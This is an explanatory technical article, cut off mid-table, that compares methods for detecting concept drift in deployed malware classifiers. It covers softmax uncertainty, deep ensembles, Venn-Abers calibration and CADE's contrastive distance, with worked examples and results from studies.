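# How deployed classifiers detect and adapt to concept drift: uncertainty, latent distance, conformal credibility and hierarchical contrastive loss compared

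## What is concept drift, and what can be done about it after deployment?

A classifier learns from labelled examples to label new inputs, on the assumption that the new inputs will resemble the examples. Concept drift is change over time in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them, and it makes a trained classifier less accurate, sometimes within months. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of Android apps to separate malicious from benign ones. Its F1 score, a measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of deployment. Over seven years of data, a classifier that was never updated missed 38% of malicious apps on average.

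### Kinds of drift

*Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes changes in three probability distributions, where x is the features of an input, such as the permissions that an app requests, and y is its true label. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, as when apps start to call some Android system functions more often and others less. Label shift is a change in P(y), the share of each class, as when malware becomes more common among new apps. The third is a change in P(y|x), the probability of a label given the features. For example, a new malware family (a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour) might have exactly the features of ordinary benign apps. Apps with those features used to be benign and are now sometimes malicious, so the classifier gets the new family wrong even if P(x) and P(y) have not changed.

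Strictly, only a change in P(y|x) is "concept drift", but security researchers use the term for all three changes because it is very hard in practice to tell how much of a classifier's error comes from each. The distinction still matters for detection, because a method that uses only features cannot find a malicious app whose features match those of benign apps. Drift detection therefore relies on new malware also having features that differ in some way from those seen before.

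Yang, Guo and colleagues make a more practical division in *CADE*, a system for finding and explaining drifting samples. A drifting sample is an input that differs enough from the training data to make the prediction on it unreliable. In Type A drift, the sample belongs to a class that was absent from the training data, such as a new malware family. In Type B, the class is known but its members have changed, as when the developers of an established family rewrite part of its code. CADE mainly addresses Type A. An app's drift type depends on the labels in use. An unseen family is a new class for a classifier that names families, but a change within the malicious class for one that only outputs "malicious" or "benign".

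Drift happens in many fields, often without anyone intending it. Face recognition, for example, gets worse as faces age. Malware authors, however, lose money when a detector catches their software, so they hide telltale features and look for new methods of attack. For this reason, Pendlebury (2021), in *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments*, argues that drift in security data is largely artificial. In tests of three Android malware classifiers, performance over time declined a great deal on malicious apps but barely on benign ones. Benign apps also change, with new programming interfaces and user tastes, but more gradually.

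### The operating loop

A deployed classifier receives inputs without their true labels. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) point out that the usual measures of accuracy all need true labels, so after release the only evidence about a particular decision is the model's own confidence in it. There are too many samples to check by hand. The security company Kaspersky observed 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025, while Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day.

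Operators can use that limited capacity in a repeating loop, usually a monthly one:

1. The classifier gives each new input a predicted label, and a drift score ranks the inputs from most familiar to most suspect.
2. The operator accepts the prediction or rejects it. Rejection means withholding the automatic decision and sending the input to a person, or to some further analysis.
3. Analysts label a small number of the new inputs.
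4. The operator adds these to the training data and retrains the classifier, which then handles the next month.

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of loop, without the rejection step, at label budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 apps a month. Fifty apps were about 1% of a month's arrivals in their data. The whole loop depends on the drift score. The main candidates are the classifier's own softmax uncertainty, CADE's distance from known classes, the conformal credibility used by Transcend and its successor Transcendent, and the pseudo loss of Chen and colleagues' hierarchical contrastive classifier (HCC).

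Such a score can be used to reject predictions or, separately, to choose which apps to label. Rejection works if this month's errors are concentrated among the withheld predictions, whereas labelling works if it makes the classifier better next month. If ten near-identical copies of an app are misclassified, an operator would want to reject all ten, but labelling one or two might be enough to correct the classifier. Herzog and colleagues therefore allow the set of rejected apps to differ from the set of labelled apps.

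For either use, the operator also needs a rule for selecting inputs from the ranking. A threshold rule selects every input above a fixed score; CADE, for example, flags a sample when its score exceeds 3.5. Under a budget rule, analysts take a fixed number of inputs from the top of the ranking. The workload can vary under a threshold rule. In their experiments, Barbero and colleagues chose thresholds to keep rejections below 15%, but the rejection rate began near that level and rose each year as drift accumulated. A budget makes the workload predictable, but in a month with little drift some of the apps analysts examine are ordinary, and in a month with a large new malware family the budget runs out before they have examined every suspect app.

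As one compromise, Herzog and colleagues aim for 400 rejections a month by resetting the threshold at the start of each month to the 2,400th highest score of the previous six months. That threshold would have produced an average of 400 rejections a month over those six months. The new month may differ from the old ones, so the actual number can exceed 400.

Much of the older literature on drift instead tests whether a whole stream of data has changed. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, use several such measures. One is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the distribution of a feature in two time windows and is 0 where the two are identical and 1 where they do not overlap. For another, they train a second classifier to tell last period's samples from this period's; if it does no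 better than chance, the two periods look alike. Other tests measure the error rate directly, but they require prompt true labels, which come late in malware detection. A stream test gives one result for a whole window, which can help an operator decide when to retrain, but not which app to withhold or which fifty apps to label. A small new family among thousands of familiar apps may also hardly change the result.

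### Counting errors

By convention malware is the "positive" class. A false negative is a malicious app that the classifier passes as benign, and a false positive is a benign app that it flags. The measures in common use are:

- false negative rate (FNR): false negatives as a share of all malicious apps;
- false positive rate (FPR): false positives as a share of all benign apps;
- precision: the share of flagged apps that really are malicious;
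- recall: the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags, which equals one minus the FNR;
- F1: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

In an invented month, a classifier receives 900 benign and 100 malicious apps. It flags 80 of the malicious apps and wrongly flags 9 of the benign ones. Precision is 80/89, or 0.90, recall is 0.80, and F1 is 160/189, or 0.85. In a later month with the same numbers of each, new malware has appeared and the classifier flags only 50 of the 100 malicious apps.

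| | Malware flagged | False alarms | FNR | FPR | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier month | 80 | 9 | 20% | 1% | 0.85 | 97.1% |
| Later month | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% | 0.63 | 94.1% |
| Calling every app benign | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 90.0% |

Accuracy, the share of all apps labeled correctly, falls by only three percentage points when the number of missed malicious apps rises from 20 to 50, because the 900 benign apps make up most of the total and most of them are easy to classify. A program that flags nothing would still be 90% accurate. F1 shows the decline because it excludes benign apps that were correctly passed.

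### Testing in time order

Even the right measure gives misleading results if the classifier trains on samples newer than those it is tested on. The usual laboratory test, ten-fold cross-validation, splits the data at random into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. With malware, a random split will probably put at least one member of every family in the training set, and one member is often enough for the classifier to recognise the others. A deployed classifier has no training examples of families that appear after it was trained.

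*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how drift affects two Android malware detectors. Drebin, which applies a linear classifier to features of the app's code and manifest, had an F1 of 0.91 in cross-validation, but only 0.58 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. MaMaDroid's F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.32. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on data that ran to the end of 2018, and Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.47.

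TESSERACT sets out three conditions for a fair test. All training data must be older than all test data. Benign and malicious apps must come from the same period, because otherwise a classifier can separate them by age, for instance by detecting a system function that did not exist when the malware was written. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in the wild.

The last condition matters because the share of malware in the test set affects F1 even when the classifier stays the same. In the earlier month of the example, the classifier had an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 1%. With the same rates on 900 malicious and 100 benign apps, it would make 720 correct detections and one false alarm, raising F1 from 0.85 to 0.89. The distortion can be far larger. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained Drebin on data that was 90% malware and tested it in time order, its F1 was 0.94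 on a test set with 90% malware and 0.45 on one with 10%. Estimates of the real share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%. Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10%, and later studies have largely done the same. Other fields need different figures. For example, most software downloads on desktop computers are malicious.

They also introduced the area under time (AUT), which summarizes performance over the whole test period as roughly the average of a monthly measure such as F1. AUT can still depend on which years are used for training and testing. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained Drebin on a single year and tested it on the next, for four successive years of the same dataset, and got AUT values of 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. A small gap between two methods on one split of the data is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

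### The shared datasets

Most comparisons of drift scores draw on a handful of Android datasets.

| Dataset | Period | Apps | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2010–2012 | about 129,000 | 4% |
| APIGraph | 2012–2018 | about 320,000 | 10% |
| AndroZoo | 2019–2021 | about 100,000 | 10% |
| Transcendent | 2014–2018 | 259,230 | 10% |

Drebin is the name of a detector, its dataset and its feature set. Most later studies still use the features, which have stayed in use longer than the dataset. They fall into eight groups: hardware the app asks for, permissions it requests, names of its components, system messages it listens for (intents), calls to restricted functions, permissions it actually uses, suspicious function calls, and network addresses in the code. Each feature is either present or absent, so an app is represented as a very long list of ones and zeros. The Transcendent data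 has over two million possible features, but Kan and colleagues found that the 10,000 most important did about as well as the full set.

The name AndroZoo also refers to both a public archive of many millions of apps and the sample that Chen and colleagues drew from it. The archive also supplied the Transcendent apps and the benign apps in APIGraph. A more recent collection, Hypercube, has begun to replace the older ones. The version used in *DRMD* (2025), a study of malware detection by reinforcement learning, has 159,839 apps from 2021 to 2023, again about 10% malicious.

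Results on one of these datasets do not always carry over to another, even when all the TESSERACT conditions hold. Chow and colleagues compared APIGraph with Transcendent over 2014 to 2018, the years both cover, and all five classifiers they tried generally scored higher on APIGraph. HCC, for example, had an average AUT of 0.91 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. The difference is probably due partly to where the apps come from. In APIGraph, practically all the benign apps were on Google Play, while 82% of the malware came from VirusShare, a repository of malicious files. In a separate experiment, they took benign apps from one group of markets and malware from another, and HCC reached an F1 of 0.94. When they swapped the markets in the test set, its F1 fell to 0.08, because it had mostly learned to recognise the market.

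The amount of drift also differs between datasets. Herzog and colleagues updated their classifiers every month and still found a severe decline in monthly F1 on Hypercube and a mild one on Transcendent, but none on APIGraph or AndroZoo. A method may look stable on the last two only because they are easier.

The "analyst labels" in these studies also come from antivirus scanners, with no analyst looking at the apps. When the loop requires a label, the researchers look up the app, often years after it appeared, on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many scanners. Chen and colleagues treat these later verdicts as the truth because they assume that scanners converge on the right answer over time. They take family names from AVClass2, which extracts them from the scanners' reports. An app counts as benign if no scanner flags it. The threshold for counting it as malicious is four detections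 in Transcendent and around fifteen in APIGraph and AndroZoo, and the researchers discard apps that fall in between.

Chow and colleagues report that a threshold of four discards over 56% of the apps in the AndroZoo archive that at least one scanner flags. These are presumably the apps on which a human analyst would hesitate. The simulated analyst never sees them, and it labels the rest instantly and, by the experiment's standard, without error. Real labels would be slower and noisier, so the published gains per label are probably somewhat higher than they would be in deployment.

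## Can a classifier's own uncertainty reveal drift?

The cheapest drift score comes from numbers that the classifier computes anyway. A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes produces a raw score z for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax uncertainty is one minus the largest of these probabilities. For a malware detector with two classes, where f(x) is the probability that app x is malicious, the formula is

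U(x) = 1 − max(f(x), 1 − f(x))

The uncertainty runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 0.5, when the two are equally likely. An app with f(x) = 0.98 has an uncertainty of 0.02, and one with f(x) = 0.55 has an uncertainty of 0.45.

A linear classifier such as Drebin outputs a score instead of a probability. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results and a constant b to get s(x) = w·x + b. It labels an app malicious if s(x) > 0, and the points where s(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. An app's distance from the boundary, or margin, is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. A small margin means high uncertainty. Chen and colleagues pass the score through a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), and use the result in place of f(x) in the formula for U. This ranks apps by uncertainty in the same order as the margin does.

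Uncertainty sampling uses the monthly label budget on the apps with the highest U. It needs no model besides the classifier and no malware family names, which CADE and HCC use in training. It also concentrates on apps whose label is in doubt. An app can be quite unlike the training data and still be obviously malicious, and an analyst's time is then better used on other apps. Chen and colleagues found uncertainty sampling hard to beat in malware detection.

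The method relies on errors lying near the decision boundary, which is plausible when drift is gradual. If the developers of a known family change their app a little at a time, its score falls towards zero, and some versions will probably be close enough to the boundary for analysts to see them. But a new family's apps can score far on the benign side from the start. They then rank at the bottom, so nobody labels them, and the retrained classifier makes the same mistake the next month. In Chen and colleagues' case study, the baseline method did not select apps from the family that caused the most false negatives.

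### The closed-world problem

Softmax probabilities must sum to one over the classes in the training data, and "none of these" is not among the options. In an invented example, a classifier knows three malware families, A, B and C:

| App | Raw scores (A, B, C) | Probabilities (A, B, C) | Softmax uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member of family A | 6, 2, 0 | 0.98, 0.018, 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Member of an unknown family | 1, −3, −5 | 0.98, 0.018, 0.002 | 0.02 |

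The unknown app scores five points lower on every family, so there is less evidence for each of them. But softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, which have not changed. The unknown app therefore gets a probability of 0.98 for a family it does not belong to.

Yang and colleagues explain that a classifier's probabilities measure relative fit. A probability of 0.98 for A means that the app fits A much better than it fits B or C, but the app may still not resemble A at all. Measuring absolute fit requires comparing the app with actual members of A, which CADE and the conformal methods do in different ways.

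*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) reports how well softmax entropy, a close relative of softmax uncertainty, separated classes held out of training from known ones on Ego4D, a collection of first-person video. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random input from a held-out class has higher entropy than one from a known class, was 0.35, while guessing would give 0.5. The model was therefore usually more confident on the classes it had never seen. On another dataset, where the classes stayed the same but the researchers removed frames from the test videos, uncertainty rose from 0.039 to 0.059 as accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.5%.

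The problem is milder for a detector that outputs only "malicious" or "benign", because it may flag an unseen family confidently and be right. The dangerous case is new malware whose known features look benign, since the detector may ignore its new features. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), an Android dataset covering 2013 to 2025, takes its static features only from 2013 training apps to avoid leaking future information, then reduces them from 501,525 to 2,390. A permission that first appears in 2020 is not on such a list, so it cannot change an app's score. It also cannot affect any other drift score computed from the same list.

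### Overlapping classes and missing data

A classifier can output a probability near 0.5 for two different reasons. The first is data (aleatoric) uncertainty. For example, a text-message backup app and a piece of spyware may request the same permissions and call the same functions. If half of all apps with that profile are malicious, 0.5 is the correct answer, and more labels will not change it. The second is model (epistemic) uncertainty, which arises when the classifier has had few comparable apps to learn from. New labels do help in this case, so an operator would rather use limited labeling capacity here, but a single softmax output does not show which kind of uncertainty is present.

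Deep ensembles estimate model uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, used ten. The procedure is:

1. Train the networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights.
2. Run the new input through all of them and average their probabilities.
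3. Compute the entropy of the average, −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.
4. Compute the entropy of each network's own output, and average those.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from that of step 3. The difference, called knowledge uncertainty, is large only if the networks disagree.

With two networks and natural logarithms, the arithmetic looks like this:

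| Probability of "benign" from each network | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The average is 0.5 in both top rows, but only the row where the networks disagree has knowledge uncertainty. If the app in the bottom row is malicious, both networks are wrong and the ensemble gives no warning. Networks can easily share an error like this because they differ only in their random start. Suppose every training app with the features of a torch app was benign. Every network will learn to associate those features with benign apps, and all ten will classify a new trojan disguised as a torch app as benign. Networks disagree where the training data leaves the answer unclear, but here they all learned the same clear pattern, which no longer holds.

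Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that needs less computation. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each training step to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time. The operator runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time, and takes the mean output as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), the gains were small beyond 20 to 30 passes.

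Training a ten-network ensemble takes ten times as much computation as training one network, and a monthly loop repeats that training every month. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, which can be one already in use if it has dropout layers, but each prediction takes dozens of passes. Because the passes all use the same trained network, their predictions tend to differ less than those of separately trained networks. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the method often underestimates model uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), which proposes a rival method, heavy input noise hardly changed the confidence from Monte Carlo dropout and only partly reduced that of an ensemble.

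Disagreement does not always improve on the plain probability, either. Yumlembam and colleagues combined their ten networks with a decision-tree model and tested the result on 310,000 Windows programs drawn at random from the same collection as the training data, so the test had no drift. The combined detector misclassified 1,496 of them. A threshold on its calibrated probability accepted 281,026 correct predictions and 96 of the errors. Thresholds on the ensemble's entropy and disagreement accepted at most 270,107 correct predictions and at least 233 errors. Under a severe shift, however, the ensemble measures were more useful as part of conformal evaluation.

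### Venn-Abers predictors

Another approach is to keep the classifier's score and attach a more honest probability to it. A probability is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 80% of the apps given a 0.8 probability of being malicious really are. Deo, Dash and colleagues, in *Prescience* (2016), proposed Venn-Abers predictors for this purpose. These give two probabilities per app:

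1. Set aside part of the training data as a calibration set, and train the classifier on the rest.
2. Compute the classifier's score for each calibration app and for the new app.
3. Provisionally label the new app benign, add it to the calibration set, and fit a step function from score to probability of malware. The function may have any shape as long as it never falls when the score rises. Its value at the new app's score is p0.
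4. Do the same with the new app labelled malicious, which gives p1.

One of the two values is perfectly calibrated if new apps come from the same distribution as the calibration set, but there is no practical way to tell which. The width of the interval between them depends on how many calibration apps have similar scores. If the new app shares a step with 99 calibration apps, 90 of them malicious, p0 is 90/100 and p1 is 91/100. If it shares a step with only four, three of them malicious, p0 is 3/5 and p1 is 4/5.

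Calibrated probabilities let an operator derive the rejection rule from costs. In an example from Deo and colleagues, a false alarm costs 3 and a missed malicious app costs 4, while an analyst's check costs 1.5 if the app is benign and 1 if it is malicious. For an app with probability p of being malicious, the expected cost is 3(1 − p) for flagging it, 4p for passing it, and 1.5(1 − p) + p for sending it to the analyst. Sending it to the analyst has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 0.33 and 0.60.

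Deo and colleagues trained three Android malware classifiers on 23,191 apps, calibrated them on another 11,595 and tested them on 89,404. The malware in the test set first appeared between early 2012 and early 2016. For each of the 17 quarters, the researchers compared the average interval width with the classifier's recall, which ranged from nearly 100% to about 76%. The intervals widened as recall fell, with a rank correlation between −0.87 and −0.92, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. The first quarter of 2016 did not fit this pattern for two of the three classifiers. Since computing the width requires no true labels, an operator could use it as an early warning.

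They also merged p0 and p1 into a single probability and measured its average distance from 0.5. This is ordinary uncertainty computed on a calibrated probability. It followed recall just as closely, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, so the interval added little here. Both results concern quarterly averages, so they have the same limits as a stream test. The training malware was mostly from before 2013, so it probably overlapped in time with the first year of the test.

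Deo and colleagues acknowledge that heavy drift can break the calibration guarantee. The closed-world problem also remains, because a Venn-Abers predictor uses only the classifier's score. If an unfamiliar app gets a score that thousands of calibration apps share, its interval will be narrow.

### Tests on dated pharmaceutical data

Ensembles owe much of their reputation to a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, mainly on image classifiers, in which their uncertainty estimates stayed the most reliable as the researchers distorted the inputs. In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of estimate on natural drift. They trained classifiers to predict whether a compound has a desired property, using results from 15 laboratory assays at the drug company AstraZeneca, each covering between 5,082 and 92,161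 compounds. They divided each assay's history into five periods by measurement date, trained on the first one, two or three periods, used the next for validation and calibration, and tested on the one after that.

The methods compared included a single network, an ensemble of 25 networks, and Monte Carlo dropout with 400 passes. The main measure was binary cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors most heavily. Seven of the assays tested activity against a specific biological target, and these drifted most because chemists moved from one series of similar compounds to another. The single network and the ensemble were each among the best methods in 13 of the 21 settings for these assays. The other eight assays measured general properties such as solubility and toxicity, and drifted less. The ensemble was among the best methods in 13 of their 24 settings, compared with 8 for Monte Carlo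 dropout.

So the 25-fold increase in training helped least where drift was strongest. Friesacher and colleagues suspect label shift, because the share of desirable compounds changed a great deal in the target assays and disagreement between networks does not capture that change. They measured the quality of the probabilities, not how well a score ranks errors, and the drift did not come from anyone trying to evade the classifier.

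Friesacher and colleagues also recalibrated the ensemble, with Venn-Abers predictors and with Platt scaling, which fits a sigmoid curve to the scores. At least one of the two improved calibration in 8 of the 15 assays when the classifiers had three periods of training data. The benefit shrank as the compounds in the test period became less similar to those in the calibration period. The best method in one period was often not the best in another, and they recommend repeating the comparison whenever newer data come in.

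## How does distance in a learned space flag unfamiliar inputs?

CADE measures how well a new input fits each known class by the input's distance from known examples of that class. Most of the effort goes into finding a space in which distance reflects that fit.

### Why raw features give poor distances

Drebin features are all ones and zeros, so the Euclidean distance between two apps is the square root of the number of features on which they differ. Every feature counts equally, so a network address found in only one app matters as much as permission to send text messages. In an invented example, two apps from the same family share ten features typical of it, and each has another 40 of its own, such as addresses and component names. They differ on 80 features, so the distance between them is √80, or about 8.9. An app from an unknown family has 30 features, and neither of the two apps has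 any of them. It differs from each on 50 + 30 = 80 features, so it is as far from each of them as they are from each other.

Adding features tends to make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect by distance, because irrelevant differences accumulate while the number of informative ones stays small. In Yang and colleagues' Android experiments, the training apps had between 5,055 and 7,296 features, depending on which family the researchers left out. They removed the features that hardly varied, leaving about 1,340, and measured each test app's distance from the centre of the nearest known family. Even then, this distance made it hard to distinguish apps from new families from new members of known families.

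### Learning a better distance

CADE replaces the raw features with an embedding, a short vector produced by a pair of neural networks called an autoencoder. The encoder compresses the input, here from 1,340 features to seven numbers, and the decoder approximately rebuilds the input from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt versions, so the embedding has to retain much of the input's information. But this objective uses no labels, so an embedding that is good for rebuilding apps may not separate their families.

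CADE therefore adds a contrastive loss, which compares training samples in pairs. The full loss is

mean of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · mean of [(1 − y) · d² + y · max(0, m − d)²]

In the reconstruction term on the left, x is an input and x̂ the decoder's version of it. In the contrastive term, d is the distance between the embeddings of two samples, and y is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they do not. The weight λ sets how much the contrastive term counts, and m is a distance called the margin. Yang and colleagues used λ = 0.1 and m = 10. With that margin, some pairs contribute as follows:

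| Pair | Distance d | Contribution before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Same family | 3 | 9 |
| Different families | 4 | (10 − 4)² = 36 |
| Different families | 12 | 0 |

Training pulls members of the same family together however close they already are, but it pushes different families apart only until they are ten units from each other. Without that limit, training could keep lowering the loss by pushing families apart indefinitely.

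A family that does not exist yet cannot be part of any training pair, so CADE assumes that the differences that separate known families from one another will also separate a new family from all of them. If a new family differs only in features that the encoder has learned to ignore, its members will land inside a known cluster, which in a malware detector may be the benign one.

### From distance to drift score

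Known families are not equally compact, even after this training, so a fixed cut-off distance would be too strict for some and too lax for others. CADE adjusts for this with the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread:

1. Average the embeddings of a class's training samples. The result is the class centroid.
2. Measure the distance from each of these samples to the centroid, and take the median of the distances.
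3. Subtract that median from each distance, ignore the signs, and take the median of the results. Multiply it by 1.4826 to get the MAD.
4. Measure the distance d from the new sample to the centroid, and compute |d − median distance| / MAD.
5. Repeat this for every known class. The smallest value is the drift score, and CADE flags the sample if it exceeds 3.5.

CADE flags a sample only if it is an outlier for every class. The constant 1.4826 scales the MAD to equal the standard deviation if the distances are normally distributed, so the threshold is roughly 3.5 standard deviations.

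Suppose a class has five training samples, at distances 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 from the centroid. The median is 1.0. The differences from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, with a median of 0.2, and multiplying by 1.4826 gives a MAD of about 0.30. If there are no other classes, new samples score as follows:

| Distance from centroid | Score | Does CADE flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.1 | Yes |
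| 1.9 | 3.0 | No |
| 1.0 | 0 | No |
| 0 (exactly on the centroid) | 3.4 | No |

Medians protect the calculation from stray training samples. If the furthest of the five were at 14 instead of 1.4, the standard deviation would jump from about 0.2 to more than 5, but the median and the MAD would stay the same.

The last row of the table looks wrong. A sample on the centroid is as typical of the class as possible, yet it scores higher than the one at 1.9. This is because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so being unusually close to the centroid raises the score just as being unusually far does. In some classes, a sample on the centroid would even exceed the threshold. For example, with training distances of 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, the MAD is 0.074 and that sample scores 13.5. Leaving out the absolute value would solve this, since only samples further out than the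 median would then score above zero.

The damage is limited because CADE uses the score only to decide which samples to flag. It then ranks the flagged samples by plain distance to the nearest centroid, so a sample on a centroid comes last. However, this ranking ignores how spread out each class is. Suppose a second class is looser, with a median distance of 4.0 and a MAD of 1.0. A sample 8 units from its centroid scores 4.0, while a sample 5 units from the compact class's centroid scores about 13.5. If these are the samples' nearest centroids, the analyst sees the first sample sooner, although it is much less unusual for its class.

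Yang and colleagues chose distance from the centroid over distance to the nearest training sample because a single outlier in the training data could make a drifting sample look familiar. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) supports this choice in a different setting. It tests a detector that measures how far network traffic lies from known benign traffic, and the centroid worked better than the nearest neighbour, the median and two other reference points. The detector's training loss shapes benign traffic into one cluster around a centre, which probably explains why the nearest neighbour did worse there than in some earlier work. A centroid can still shift if the training data contain noise or planted samples.

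Measuring one distance from a centroid also treats every class as a ball, though some are probably longer in one direction than another. Vieira, Choren and Sant'Ana (2025), in *Contrastive Autoencoding with Gaussian Confidence Regions for Concept Drift Detection in IDS*, fitted an ellipsoid to each class of network attack instead. The average F1 rose from 0.25 for their baseline to 0.39, which is still low.

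### Tests with families left out of training

The main experiment simulates Type A drift, the arrival of a new class. Yang and colleagues took 3,317 malicious apps from eight families in the Drebin dataset and left one family out. They trained on the oldest 80% of the apps in the other seven families and tested on the remaining 20% plus all of the missing family, then repeated this for each family. They did the same with IDS2018, a collection of network traffic with one benign class and three kinds of attack, leaving out one attack at a time. The underlying classifiers had accuracies of 99.8% and 100% on known classes. Adding the missing class to the test set lowered the averages to 62% and 56%.

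A "positive" is a sample from the missing class, and F1 measures how well the drift score finds these samples. The researchers simulated an analyst working down each ranked list and reported the F1 at the best stopping point. "Effort" is the number of samples inspected by that point, divided by the number of samples from the missing class in the test set.

| Drift score | Drebin: F1 | Drebin: effort | IDS2018: F1 | IDS2018: effort |
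|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 1.70 |
| Transcend | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.72 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Flagging every sample | 0.53 | 3.4 | 0.59 | 2.7 |

The last row, calculated from the class sizes, shows that new samples made up 38% of the average test set for Drebin and 44% for IDS2018. They would be much rarer in an ordinary month, so precision would be lower. Also, only the experimenter knows the best stopping point. A real analyst can stop when the list seems to have run out of new samples, but would often stop too early or too late.

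CADE still leads by a wide margin. In one test, with the Iconosys family left out of training, nearly all of the first 150 apps on CADE's list were new, and they included almost the whole family. An analyst using Transcend's list would have to inspect about 350 apps to find most of the family, and more than half of those apps would be familiar. The first 600 apps on the plain autoencoder's list would include only a little over 80% of the family.

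The plain autoencoder had the same number of layers and embedding size as CADE but no contrastive term, so the gap in their results comes from the labels. With the usual threshold of 3.5, the plain autoencoder found no drifting samples, and the researchers had to set its threshold to zero to get a ranking.

Transcend ranks inputs by conformal credibility, which requires a measure of how unusual an input is. Yang and colleagues used the classifier's own softmax probability as that measure, so Transcend missed the same kinds of input as softmax uncertainty does. On IDS2018, its F1 was above 0.99 when the attack left out of training was DoS-Hulk, which floods a server with requests. Its average F1 of 0.65 and very large spread suggest that it did nearly as well on a second attack and missed the third entirely. The plain softmax ranking had the same average recall as Transcend, 0.67, with the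 same spread, so it probably missed the same attack. On Drebin, the softmax ranking was close to CADE and well ahead of Transcend, so CADE's lead over this simplest baseline was much smaller than its lead over Transcend.

CADE also has settings that an operator must choose before the new class arrives. F1 hardly changed for thresholds from 2.0 to 3.5, but the margin mattered more. On Drebin, F1 stayed between 0.91 and 0.96 for margins from 5 to 20, but on IDS2018 it was 0.72 with a margin of 5, 0.96 with 10, 0.77 with 15 and 0.98 with 20. Changing the weight λ had similarly erratic effects on IDS2018. The IDS2018 mean covers only three attacks, so one bad result moves it a great deal, but an operator still has little guidance on which values to choose.

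### Retraining on Marvin, and a company's Windows malware

Yang and colleagues tested Type B drift, change within known classes, more briefly. They trained a classifier on Drebin to tell malicious apps from benign ones, then applied it to Marvin, a somewhat newer collection of 9,592 benign and 9,179 malicious apps. Its F1 on Marvin was 0.70. They then randomly split Marvin in half. They used CADE and Transcend separately to choose apps from one half to label and add to the training data, and tested on the other half.

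| F1 after retraining on apps chosen by | 100 labels | 150 labels | 200 labels | 250 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Transcend | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

(The paper's text gives 0.74 as Transcend's result for 150 labels, but its table gives that result for 200.) CADE's selection took 1.2 hours and Transcend's took 10. The difference in F1 is striking, but the experiment didn't compare either method with choosing apps at random. Since Marvin differs from Drebin as a whole, almost any 100 apps from it might have helped, and Transcend's choices may have been unusually poor. Because the split was random, the chosen apps and the test apps also come from the same years, whereas an operator labels this month's apps to prepare for next month's.

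The test closest to practice used 20,613 Windows malware files from 395 families, which the security company Blue Hexagon collected between August 2019 and February 2020. The researchers trained CADE on the 5, 10 or 15 largest families in the period up to 10 January and tested it on all the families that appeared in the following month. Families counted as "unseen" if they were absent from the training set, so some of them already existed before the test month.

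| Known families | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unseen families found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 161 of 165 |
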